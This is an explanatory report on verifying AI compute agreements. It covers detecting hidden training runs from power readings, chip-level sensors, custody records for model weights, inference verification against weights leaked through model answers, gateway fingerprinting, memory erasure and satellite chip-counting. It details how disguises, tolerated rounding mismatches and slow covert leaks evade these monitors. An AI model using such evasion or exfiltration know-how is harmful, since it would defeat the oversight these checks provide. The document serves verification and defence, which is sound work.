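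The line's frequency drifts because one overheating chip or congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks only for a peak at one fixed frequency will then miss the line, so Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that tracks it.

### Following a line that drifts

Data-centre owners keep their power measurements private, so the study used simulated ones. Its model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studies how AI data centres affect the electricity grid. In the simulation, each run's power use rises and falls at its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second, and drops by about 30% during the exchange. This drop is smaller than in the *EasyRider* example, so detection is, if anything, harder.

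The simulated facility devotes 90% of its peak computing power to one dominant training run, while eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The comparison facility has the same small jobs but runs inference in place of the dominant run. The detector, a line tracker borrowed from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves, has to tell the two facilities apart:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
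2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuated at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz).
3. It divides each strength by the typical strength in the same frame and takes the logarithm. The result is the "contrast" of that frequency. This step prevents a general rise in power from passing for a line.
4. It picks one frequency per frame so as to collect as much contrast as possible, but deducts one point for every step to a neighbouring frequency between frames.
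5. It divides the total by the number of frames and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The score is therefore

Score = (total contrast − frequency steps taken) ÷ number of frames

Suppose a line has a contrast of 2 in each of 36 frames, making it about seven times as strong as the typical fluctuation. If it never moves, it scores 2. If it moves one step between each frame and the next, it loses 35 points and scores (72 − 35) ÷ 36, or about 1.03. This is still above the threshold of roughly 0.91, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1% of simulated facilities without a dominant training run would trigger an alarm. Inference also produces strong fluctuations in individual frames, but they occur at unrelated frequencies, and the deductions for jumping between them cancel most of the gain. The paper's inference example scored 0.73.

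When runs were not disguised, the tracker detected all of them under moderate drift and 96% under the most extreme drift in the study. A conventional fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was stable but only 23% under moderate drift. The tracker also came within four percentage points of a theoretical benchmark that uses the exact frequency profile of both facilities, so a better analysis of the same recordings of undisguised runs could improve detection only slightly.

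A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection just as much, because the highs and lows of a one-second cycle cancel out. A meter with a built-in filter against fast fluctuations would need about 3.4 readings per second.

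Power swings in real training runs may be slower than in the simulated ones, however. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that measured swings repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Some of these would fall below 0.3 Hz, the lowest frequency the tracker searches. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but they did not test runs that slow.

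### Disguise, and a day of observation

The study tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. The most effective setting hid 55% of five-minute windows, and a further variant of the same disguise hid 73%.

In the simulation, 13% of training runs under the strongest disguise went undetected for a full day, which contains 288 five-minute windows. If each window gave the verifier an independent 27% chance of detection, a disguised run would have practically no chance of lasting that long undetected.

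Repeated windows help less than this calculation suggests because a run keeps the same rhythm and background jobs all day. A run that is hard to detect in one window will probably be hard to detect in the next. The 27% is an average over very different runs. The tracker flagged some of them often, but it flagged the hardest group in only 1–7% of windows, and 15 of the 200 runs in 2% or fewer. An honest facility triggers an alarm in 1% of windows, so the tracker barely distinguished those 15 runs from honest operation.

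False alarms also accumulate. With a 1% false alarm rate per window, an honest facility would trigger about three alarms a day, with a 94% chance of at least one. The verifier therefore cannot treat a single alarm as a violation and needs a rule for combining many weak results.

Kimpson and colleagues keep a running total that starts at 1 and sound an alarm if it reaches 1,000. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows from honest facilities to calculate p, roughly the share of honest windows that scored at least as high, and multiply the total by 1 ÷ (2√p). A window in the top 1% multiplies the total by at least 5, and a median one by about 0.7. For an honest facility the multipliers average about 1, so the total will reach 1,000 in at most one honest facility in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. The largest possible multiplier is about 35, so an alarm takes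 at least two windows. A simulation of 2,000 days of honest operation produced three false alarms, close to the intended rate of 0.1%.

With this rule, the verifier caught 44% of runs under the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Under the less effective setting, it caught 68% within an hour and all of them within six. Longer observation helps only when a disguised run looks at least slightly different from honest work. For 25 of the 200 runs under the strongest disguise, the running total did not grow on average, so this test would not flag them however long the verifier watched.

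These disguises did not slow the chips down, but they made training less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model of 30 million parameters with and without them. To reach the same quality, the strongest disguise needed 93% more compute and a less effective one needed 267% more. When the researchers tuned the training settings separately for honest and disguised runs, the extra compute for the strongest disguise fell to 81%. They searched only a limited range of options, so an operator with more time might find a disguise that needs less extra compute. Nobody knows whether the penalty would be similar for a model thousands of times larger. If it were, hiding a run would take nearly twice as many chip-hours, and the operator would have to explain the extra hours in the compute accounts.

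### Sensors closer to the chip

Other groups have measured real chips with much finer instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their recordings cover 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. It relied largely on the short dip in power when the chip updates the weights. The facility-level tracker relies instead on the exchange between chips, which does not occur when a chip works alone.

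*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that needs no external instrument. Once a second, it reads nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. That rate is too slow for the facility tracker, but this classifier uses nine signals from each chip and does not depend on a one-second rhythm. It identified training with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 3% across nine types of chip.

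| Study | Sensor and readings per second | Who controls the sensor | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Rack or facility meter (simulated), 2 or more | Verifier | 96–100% of training windows detected | 27% of windows; 87% of runs after a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip, 10 million | Verifier | 97% accuracy | 48–88%; at least 98% with an added rule |
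| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip, 1 | Operator, unless the hardware protects them | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |

The last column shows how each detector performed on a disguise it was not trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp's result depended on a rule that searches for the dip in power at each weight update. Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari's test was harder in one respect, because in the last round the evader could study the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. Their detector did best on training across several chips, the case that matters most, and caught at least 99.6% of those disguised runs.

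Who controls the sensor matters more than these differences in accuracy. An operator who runs the software on a chip can make the counters report false values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-resistant hardware between the counters and the verifier, but no such hardware is ready. Their method already suits a cloud provider that wants to know what its customers are running, because a customer does not control the underlying machine. A rival state would need an external probe, which requires access to individual chips and probably a permanent presence on site.

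A classifier with a high accuracy score may also fail on new recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to its own recordings from the same type of chip. One missed a hidden training run completely, and the other labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The sampling rates and workloads differed, so this is not a fair ranking of methods, but a verifier would face similar differences at every new site.

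That paper's own detector learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds. The detector needed no examples of cheating, but it did need clean recordings of honest work. If the operator secretly trains while the verifier is making those recordings, the detector can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm that would reveal the fault. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and spread them over several days, because a short recording from one day led to false alarms on 29% of the same work on other days. The tests also left out the disguise that had weakened detection most in the two earlier studies.

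### Other rhythms, and power that has been smoothed

All the facility-level results come from simulation. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements but could not check it against data from a whole facility. The model of inference has weaker support, since Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how servers schedule requests. They deliberately made its fluctuations large so that the test would not be too easy. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false alarm rate for honest operators will exceed 1%.

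Some workloads other than training are also regular. Servers that only read prompts, or that process a large batch of documents overnight, may repeat the same steps in a steady cycle. The power controller of an individual A100 chip produced a line at around 0.4 Hz, inside the band the tracker searches. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle and requests arriving at regular intervals. Three classifiers, all more elaborate than the tracker alone, labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. A verifier could compile a list of lines at each site known not to come from training, but it would need access to the equipment, and an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

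One of the five loads ran complete training steps and discarded the results. It drew the same power as real training, so no analysis of the power readings could distinguish the two. Someone hiding a training run has no reason to use such a decoy, but it matters for the accounting method that compares a job's power use with the expected pattern, because a matching pattern does not prove that the declared training took place.

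The rhythm may also disappear before it reaches the meter even when no one is trying to hide it. Large swings in power use can destabilise the grid, and utilities have begun to restrict them. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the American utility Southern Company limits a facility's power oscillations to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates the main oscillation of a 100,000-chip cluster at about 25 megawatts, so a cluster of that size would probably need to smooth its power use to stay within such a limit.

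Partial smoothing may do little to hinder detection. In the simulations, a filter that removed half of the signal at one frequency lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most two percentage points, although one that removed nearly all of the signal in the middle of the band roughly halved detection. Batteries large enough to flatten the load would erase the line at the facility's meter. The verifier could then put a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside each rack, as in the *EasyRider* design, the verifier would need many meters close to the chips instead of one at the edge of the site.

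Asynchronous training is harder to recognise. Three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings of a simulated asynchronous run. None of these studies reports a test on reinforcement learning, which involves so much inference that a steady rhythm in power use might appear only while the chips update the weights.

### A pattern does not give a quantity

Even a correct alarm does not show which model the chips were training or whether the run exceeded the permitted size. Smaller training runs continued during OpenAI's pause in August 2026, so a meter could have detected their power pattern whether or not the company was keeping its promise about the largest run. To distinguish a permitted small run from a forbidden large one, the verifier would have to estimate the amount of computation.

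Total energy gives only a rough estimate of computation, because the operator controls much of the variation in energy per operation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much computation could be hidden from a power meter. They express it as a share of what the machine could do in the same period if it ran at full speed on declared work. In a test, they hid 41% of that capacity without raising the energy reading above what declared work could explain. Their worst-case limit is 116%, so a meter alone could miss an entire machine's worth of computation. The limit exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than declared work.

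The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier can also rerun the declared jobs, knows the chips' clock speed, and can safely make further assumptions about the hidden work and the machine's idle power. No method can yet read the clock speed reliably from outside. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and did not establish how the limit would change for a whole facility. If the 0.059 limit also applied to a cluster of 100,000 chips, the unexplained capacity would equal the full output of 5,900 chips, more than the 4,800 left unexplained by a two-point error in utilisation.

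## Verifying where model weights are sent

Even a perfect record of compute use would not show where a model's weights were sent after training, because copying them uses almost no chip time. Nuclear inspectors can seal a container of uranium and later check that none is missing, but copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a similar check would not detect a theft. The copying may also take less time than an inspector needs to reach the machine room.

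### How long a copy takes

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Sending it at 100 gigabits per second, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre, would take 80 seconds. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 116 days.

A limit on outgoing traffic therefore can't prevent a transfer, but it gives someone time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model in which each day of the transfer carries the same probability of detection, p. A transfer lasting T days then goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, a one-terabyte file gives these results:

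| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | almost 100% |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 94% |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 55% |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 0.3% |

The file may be smaller than the verifier expects. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could shrink a small language model 16-fold with little loss of quality, and their results suggest that larger models may shrink further. A 16-fold reduction would cut the 116 days to about seven and raise the chance of going undetected from 0.3% to 69%. The verifier should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful version of the model, but nobody has established how small that is for the most capable models.

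Very tight bandwidth limits suit sites that only train models. A site that serves customers has to send them answers, and the fingerprinting paper assumes that streaming output one token at a time takes about 200 bytes per token. At that size, a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would allow 500 tokens per second, a quarter of what the paper assumes a single chip can produce. Sending bare text would take far less bandwidth, but a large service would still need a limit many times higher than 100 kilobytes per second.

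Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that slowing a leak to days or weeks gives a security team a chance to intervene, while slowing it to years may mean the model is no longer worth stealing by the time it arrives. The longer delay is more reassuring to a company protecting its investment than to a treaty verifier, because an old model may still have the capabilities that the treaty was meant to contain.

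These checks cover only weights sent over cables. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the verifier would still need guards and searches at the doors.

### Recording an authorised transfer

Most transfers of weights are legitimate. A company trains a model at one site and serves it from several others, places copies with a cloud partner, or gives one to an outside evaluator or a government. A custody record for such a transfer could work as follows:

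1. Before sending the file, the operator computes its hash and enters it in a ledger that the verifier can check.
2. The sender signs a statement giving the hash, the recipient, the time and the purpose.
3. The recipient computes the hash of the file it received, compares the two, and signs a receipt.
4. The verifier compares both signed records with the ledger and checks what the recipient's machines are running.

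The ledger has to be hard to alter. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a "model ledger" in the form of a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into one short value that changes if anyone edits an old entry. A separate logging device would hold the key for signing entries. Servers would check each model against the ledger when they load it and keep their own lists of the hashes they encounter. Someone would have to alter many independent systems at once to remove an entry without trace.

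How much the two signatures prove depends on who receives the weights. When a company sends weights from its training site to its own serving site, it provides both signatures, so they help against carelessness but not deception. The verifier would need its own equipment or inspector at one end, much as some fisheries rules put observers aboard when one ship transfers its catch to another at sea. A cloud partner keeps separate records, and a false receipt would require the two companies to collude. An evaluator or government has its own reasons to record the transfer accurately, but it then holds a complete copy that it could pass on, so the operator has to trust its security as well as its honesty. An evaluator who can run the tests on the operator's machines doesn't need a copy.

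The record covers only declared transfers. If the operator makes a second copy of the weights and sends it elsewhere without declaring it, every entry in the record will still be correct.

### Checking what runs on arrival

A matching hash shows that the right file reached the recipient's storage, but the recipient could still load something else onto its chips. A verifier could check for this by having the chips report what they hold. In a design by Baker and colleagues, the operator declares which memory locations or data packets will contain the weights each time it loads a job, and protected system software enforces the rules on that declaration. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends developing such checks from "attestation", a feature of some existing processors that produces a signed report of the software they are running. Like other on-chip security,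 these checks require the verifier to trust hardware in someone else's possession.

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can instead send the recipient's system a prompt and compare its reply with the trusted copy's. Rinberg and colleagues report that a method by Karvonen and colleagues could detect almost perfectly, from no more than 300 tokens of output, that a provider had substituted a version compressed to four bits per weight. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because providers serving the same open model have produced noticeably different results through ordinary differences in software and settings.

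Rounding errors can make the comparison much more precise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two chips of the same type gave bit-identical results when they ran the same model with the same software and settings. Changing the number format altered the results most, followed by changing the software for one central part of the calculation and then changing the type of chip. Because rounding errors depend on the hardware, software and settings, a bit-for-bit rerun will usually fail if the recipient uses a different setup from the one it declared. Some changes, such as minor firmware updates, do not affect the results, so a match does not confirm every detail of the setup.

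### When the file has changed

Changing a single weight out of 500 billion produces a completely different hash, and comparing the two hashes doesn't show whether the files are nearly identical or unrelated. Serving sites often convert weights to a more compact number format, and many customers fine-tune a model for their own use. Either change means the hash of the model in service will no longer match the ledger, even if the operator is honest.

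When a weight file is changed, the operator can add a new entry to the record, naming the original file as its parent. If the file was converted to another format, the verifier can repeat the conversion with the recorded settings and check whether the result has the new hash. Fine-tuning is itself a training run, so the verifier would need re-execution to confirm that the new weights came from the old ones. Hashes are of little help in finding copies outside the record, because a search for known hashes will find only exact duplicates.

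Model fingerprinting relies on features that survive such changes. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, which are marks the owner places in the weights to recognise a stolen copy later. They compared watermarks with two other defences, making the weights harder to compress and making them harder for a thief to assemble, and judged watermarks the most promising because they required few resources and were reasonably robust. If the owner puts a different mark in each copy it distributes, the mark could also show whose copy leaked.

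A watermark is useful only after someone has found a suspect model and examined it. It cannot reveal a copy running on a private server or show how many copies exist. The method also protects owners against theft, but a treaty verifier may be worried that the owner will send the weights abroad, and the owner has the unmarked original. A rival can also train a new model on an existing model's answers without any transfer of weights, although Brown and colleagues note that models made this way usually perform significantly worse than the original.

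### Looking for weights in ordinary answers

A server that answers customers has to send data out, so someone who controls it could try to hide pieces of the weights in its answers. Rinberg and colleagues developed a way to detect this, called inference verification. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number generated from a starting value called a seed determines which one it sends. Anyone who knows the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have sent.

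In this system, a gateway logs every prompt and answer with the seed and the versions of the model and code. A separate verification server reruns a random sample, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. Rerunning an answer takes less compute than producing it because the model can process the finished text in a single pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it.

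Honest servers don't match the rerun perfectly, because small rounding differences can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible value. The verifier has to tolerate these differences, and a dishonest server can exploit that tolerance. Rinberg and colleagues therefore calculate the most that any hidden message could carry:

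Maximum leak = sum over all tokens of log₂(number of tokens the verifier would accept at that position)

If the verifier would accept only one token at a position, the server has no choice and can leak nothing there. If the verifier would accept two, the server can leak one bit. Without verification, a server running a model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens could leak up to 17 bits at each position. This calculation does not require guessing which technique the attacker will use.

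The tests covered four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts taken from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, verification reduced the possible leak to less than 0.5% of the maximum, which would slow an attacker at least 200-fold. If a server sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract puts it below 1% but the main text gives 0.01%.

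If a leak is spread over many messages, the verifier can check a random sample instead of every message. When 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Messages without hidden data can also contain mismatches, so one mismatched message is weak evidence of a leak, and the verifier may need to collect many. A sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100 messages with hidden data.

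These results hold only if the logs are complete, the attacker cannot predict the sample or choose the random numbers, and the verification server is honest. The study also excludes physical theft and any route out of the building other than the model's answers. A company defending itself against an intruder can try to meet these conditions and block the other routes. If the company itself is the suspect, an outside verifier would have to control or independently check the gateway, the logs and the verification server, because the company owns all three.

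### An alarm that can run for months

Rinberg and colleagues scored individual tokens but left open how to combine the scores over time. The method of combining them matters because false alarms accumulate over millions of tokens, as they do over repeated power readings. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, turned the earlier rule into an alarm that sounds at the first token classed as dangerous. It sounded in at least 98% of the simulated sequences of honest traffic, but never in one of their two kinds of attack.

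Counting mismatches doesn't work well either, because between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one, depending on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore also consider how close the choice between tokens was. A rounding error can easily cause a mismatch when two tokens were nearly tied, but is unlikely to when one was clearly ahead. Their test sets seven thresholds for the expected token's lead and records whether each response contains a mismatch beyond each threshold.

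For every threshold, the test keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each response, it multiplies the total by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the response contained such a mismatch and 0 if it did not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses do, and λ is a weight that the test chooses from earlier responses. Suppose q is 10% and λ has its largest permitted value, which is then 5. A response with a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5, and one without halves it. If honest responses trigger the event 10% of the time, these changes balance out and the total does not grow on average. The alarm sounds when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. As with the running total that Kimpson and colleagues used for power readings, the guarantee holds however long the verifier watches: the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

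The researchers tested the method on four models against two attackers. The stronger attacker, unlike the weaker one, knew the random seed and could make its changes look more like rounding errors. Each case used 1,000 sequences of 250 responses, drawn repeatedly from the same 250 test responses.

| Model | Weaker attacker: median responses before the alarm | Stronger attacker: highest leak tested (bits per token) | Share of those sequences detected within 250 responses |
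|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The test detected the weaker attacker every time and raised no false alarms. Against the stronger attacker, the result depended on the model. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B produced more mismatches in honest use, including some where one token was clearly ahead, so the attacker's changes were harder to distinguish. Both use a "mixture of experts" design that activates only part of the model for each token, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. Slower leaks were harder to detect. On Qwen3-32B, the test detected every sequence at 0.026 bits per token but only 5.6% of sequences at 0.010 bits per token.

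A horizon of 250 responses is short for a service that produces that many almost instantly, and a verifier could watch for much longer. It is unknown whether this would catch the remaining leaks. If an attack triggers the events no more often than honest traffic does, further observation adds no evidence. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the verifier measures normal behaviour while the server is known to be honest, and measures it again when the software or the typical prompts change. If the operator is already leaking data during that measurement, the leak becomes part of the baseline.

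### What a small leak amounts to

Even with a 200-fold slowdown, a large cluster could leak a model within days. The fingerprinting paper converts the limit found by Rinberg and colleagues into about 0.1 bits per token and applies it to 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. Such a cluster could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the attacker controls every answer and the cluster is always busy. At the 0.030 bits per token that the newer test failed to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same cluster would need just under eight days.

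Small secrets take much less time to leak than model weights. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that leak rates too low for bulk theft of weights could still carry other valuable information. For example, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 10,000 tokens at 0.030 bits per token. If encrypted copies of the weights are already outside the building, leaking their key could be enough to decrypt them.

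The more complete remedy is to use the exact reruns that Cankaya proposes, which would remove the tolerance that hides the leak. His experiments support this approach for two widely used inference programs, except for certain routines that handle models stored in compact integer formats. Those routines added numbers in an order that changed unpredictably from run to run. An agreement could ban them. But exact reruns would have to work at the scale of a commercial service, with its constant software changes, before a verifier could rely on them.

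### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the boundary

Inference verification depends on accurate logs, and the fingerprinting paper proposes a device that would let a verifier check them without reading the traffic. This "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, usually at the point where the operator has decrypted incoming traffic. Like the network taps in Cankaya's design, it would hash the contents of data packets in both directions and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later demand the data behind any hash for a rerun in a sealed facility.

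The device is still only a design. Its designers intend it for links of 100 gigabits per second, but the only version they report is a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower. They argue that engineers have already built the main components for other purposes at the required speeds, and that a small team could build a small demonstration in a few months.

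Neither side has to trust a processor that belongs to the other. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. Before the hashes leave, a device controlled by the operator evens out their timing so that the verifier's equipment cannot send hidden signals. Glass splitters give each side a copy of the other's output to check. The gateway also overwrites the free fields in packet headers with random numbers so that no one can use those fields to carry messages. Both sides contribute to each number, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result.

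The paper estimates that a site with 100,000 chips would produce at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, and that storing it would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. More efficient storage could probably reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

The verifier would check only a sample of records. According to the paper, if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding one. This sampling can detect habitual misreporting by an operator but would probably miss a single transfer of weights. One terabyte is less than a millionth of 1,260 petabytes, so if the records are of equal size, 3,200 challenges spread over the year would have about a 0.25% chance of hitting any part of it. With 3,200 challenges every day, the chance would rise to about 60%. Automatic screening of all stored traffic and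 limits on volume would therefore matter more than random challenges for catching a short transfer.

The device would improve the custody record for declared transfers by giving the verifier its own evidence that a particular file left at a particular time. Its main weakness is that data hidden in the model's answers would pass through and receive a valid hash. The design also does not restrict hidden messages in incoming prompts or record traffic between chips inside the site. Others would have to guard the building, rule out radio signals and other unofficial channels, and run the sealed facility.

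### Deleting a copy

A treaty or contract may require the holder of a model to delete it. An inspector who watches the deletion cannot prove that every copy is gone, because a wiped drive looks the same whether or not someone copied its contents first. The inspector would also need a complete history of the file since training, including every backup and every hour when someone could have copied it.

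A verifier can establish the narrower fact that a device has erased its memory. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested methods in which the verifier orders the erasure and the device returns a proof. The device generally has to fill its memory with new data and then answer a question that it can answer in time only if it has stored all of that data, which leaves no room for the old contents. The methods were practical without special security hardware, although slow devices took several seconds, and no single method was best in every setting.

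Those tests were on cheap internet-connected devices such as sensors, and aimed to remove malicious software. An AI data centre would be much harder to test. The verifier has to know how much memory the device has, because an undeclared drive could keep the file while the declared ones pass the test. The device must also have no outside help in answering. Size alone is a practical obstacle, because filling one petabyte of storage over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 22 hours.

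A successful wipe proves that a particular device no longer held the weights when the test ended. This is useful when a company returns rented servers or an evaluator finishes its work, but on its own it shows only that one copy is gone. A wipe is much more informative if the device has been under observation since the weights arrived. If an evaluator received the file on a sealed machine with no network connection, and inspectors found the seals intact before the wipe, the main remaining doubt is whether the seals and guards were good enough.

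## How many AI chips can be located

Compute accounting, power meters and custody records apply to sites the verifier already knows about. To rule out undeclared sites, the verifier also has to know how many AI chips exist and where they are. The main public source is *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, uses Epoch's data to estimate the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had assigned 15.7 million of them to an owning company and identified the facilities housing 15%.

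These totals appear to measure computing capacity, so an inspector could not check them by counting chips. Epoch AI converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Its *Changelog* equates one million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the world total, which is consistent with a total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

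### Owner, building and use

A verifier cannot determine which building a chip is in just from knowing who owns it, or what the chip is computing just from knowing the building.

Epoch AI's ownership figures show roughly how much compute each company bought, but not the serial numbers or addresses of individual chips. According to Epoch's *Methodology*, the estimate for Nvidia starts from the company's reported sales. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending figures. Chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's, and Epoch does not try to establish which country a chip is in.

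Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of this too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

The bound is uncertain because the estimates behind it are too rough to show whether a million chips are missing. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, an error of about a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the whole bound. A month earlier, it had cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, according to its separate *Changelog* for sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% confidence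 interval that spans a factor of about two, and it covers only the five largest chip designers.

The figure for buildings has changed more. The 15% dates from 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% across 86 sites by September 2026. The latest estimate, in the *Methodology* for Epoch's data-centre database, is 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage roughly tripled while the world's stock of chips was growing fast, so the 15% mostly reflected how much searching Epoch had done by then.

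Even the newer figure does not show what inspectors with legal powers could find. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and relies on news reports, permits, company statements and commercial satellite images. Inspectors could demand customer lists from manufacturers and consumption records from utilities, and enter the buildings. But the owners of most sites in the database had announced them or applied for permits, so the count is little evidence of how easily anyone could find a site that its owner was hiding.

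Coverage is also uneven between countries. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a set of maps based on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Outsiders can still estimate a Chinese site's computing capacity once they know about it. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents.

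Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site, because rental agreements tend to be secret. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

### What gives a data centre away

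Epoch AI searches satellite images for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment also indicates a data center's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. The method works less well on Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

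As a site gets smaller, its equipment looks more like that of ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small | Few buildings from above; in power records, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
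| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings and electricity customers in the United States alone |

The smallest sites fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them.

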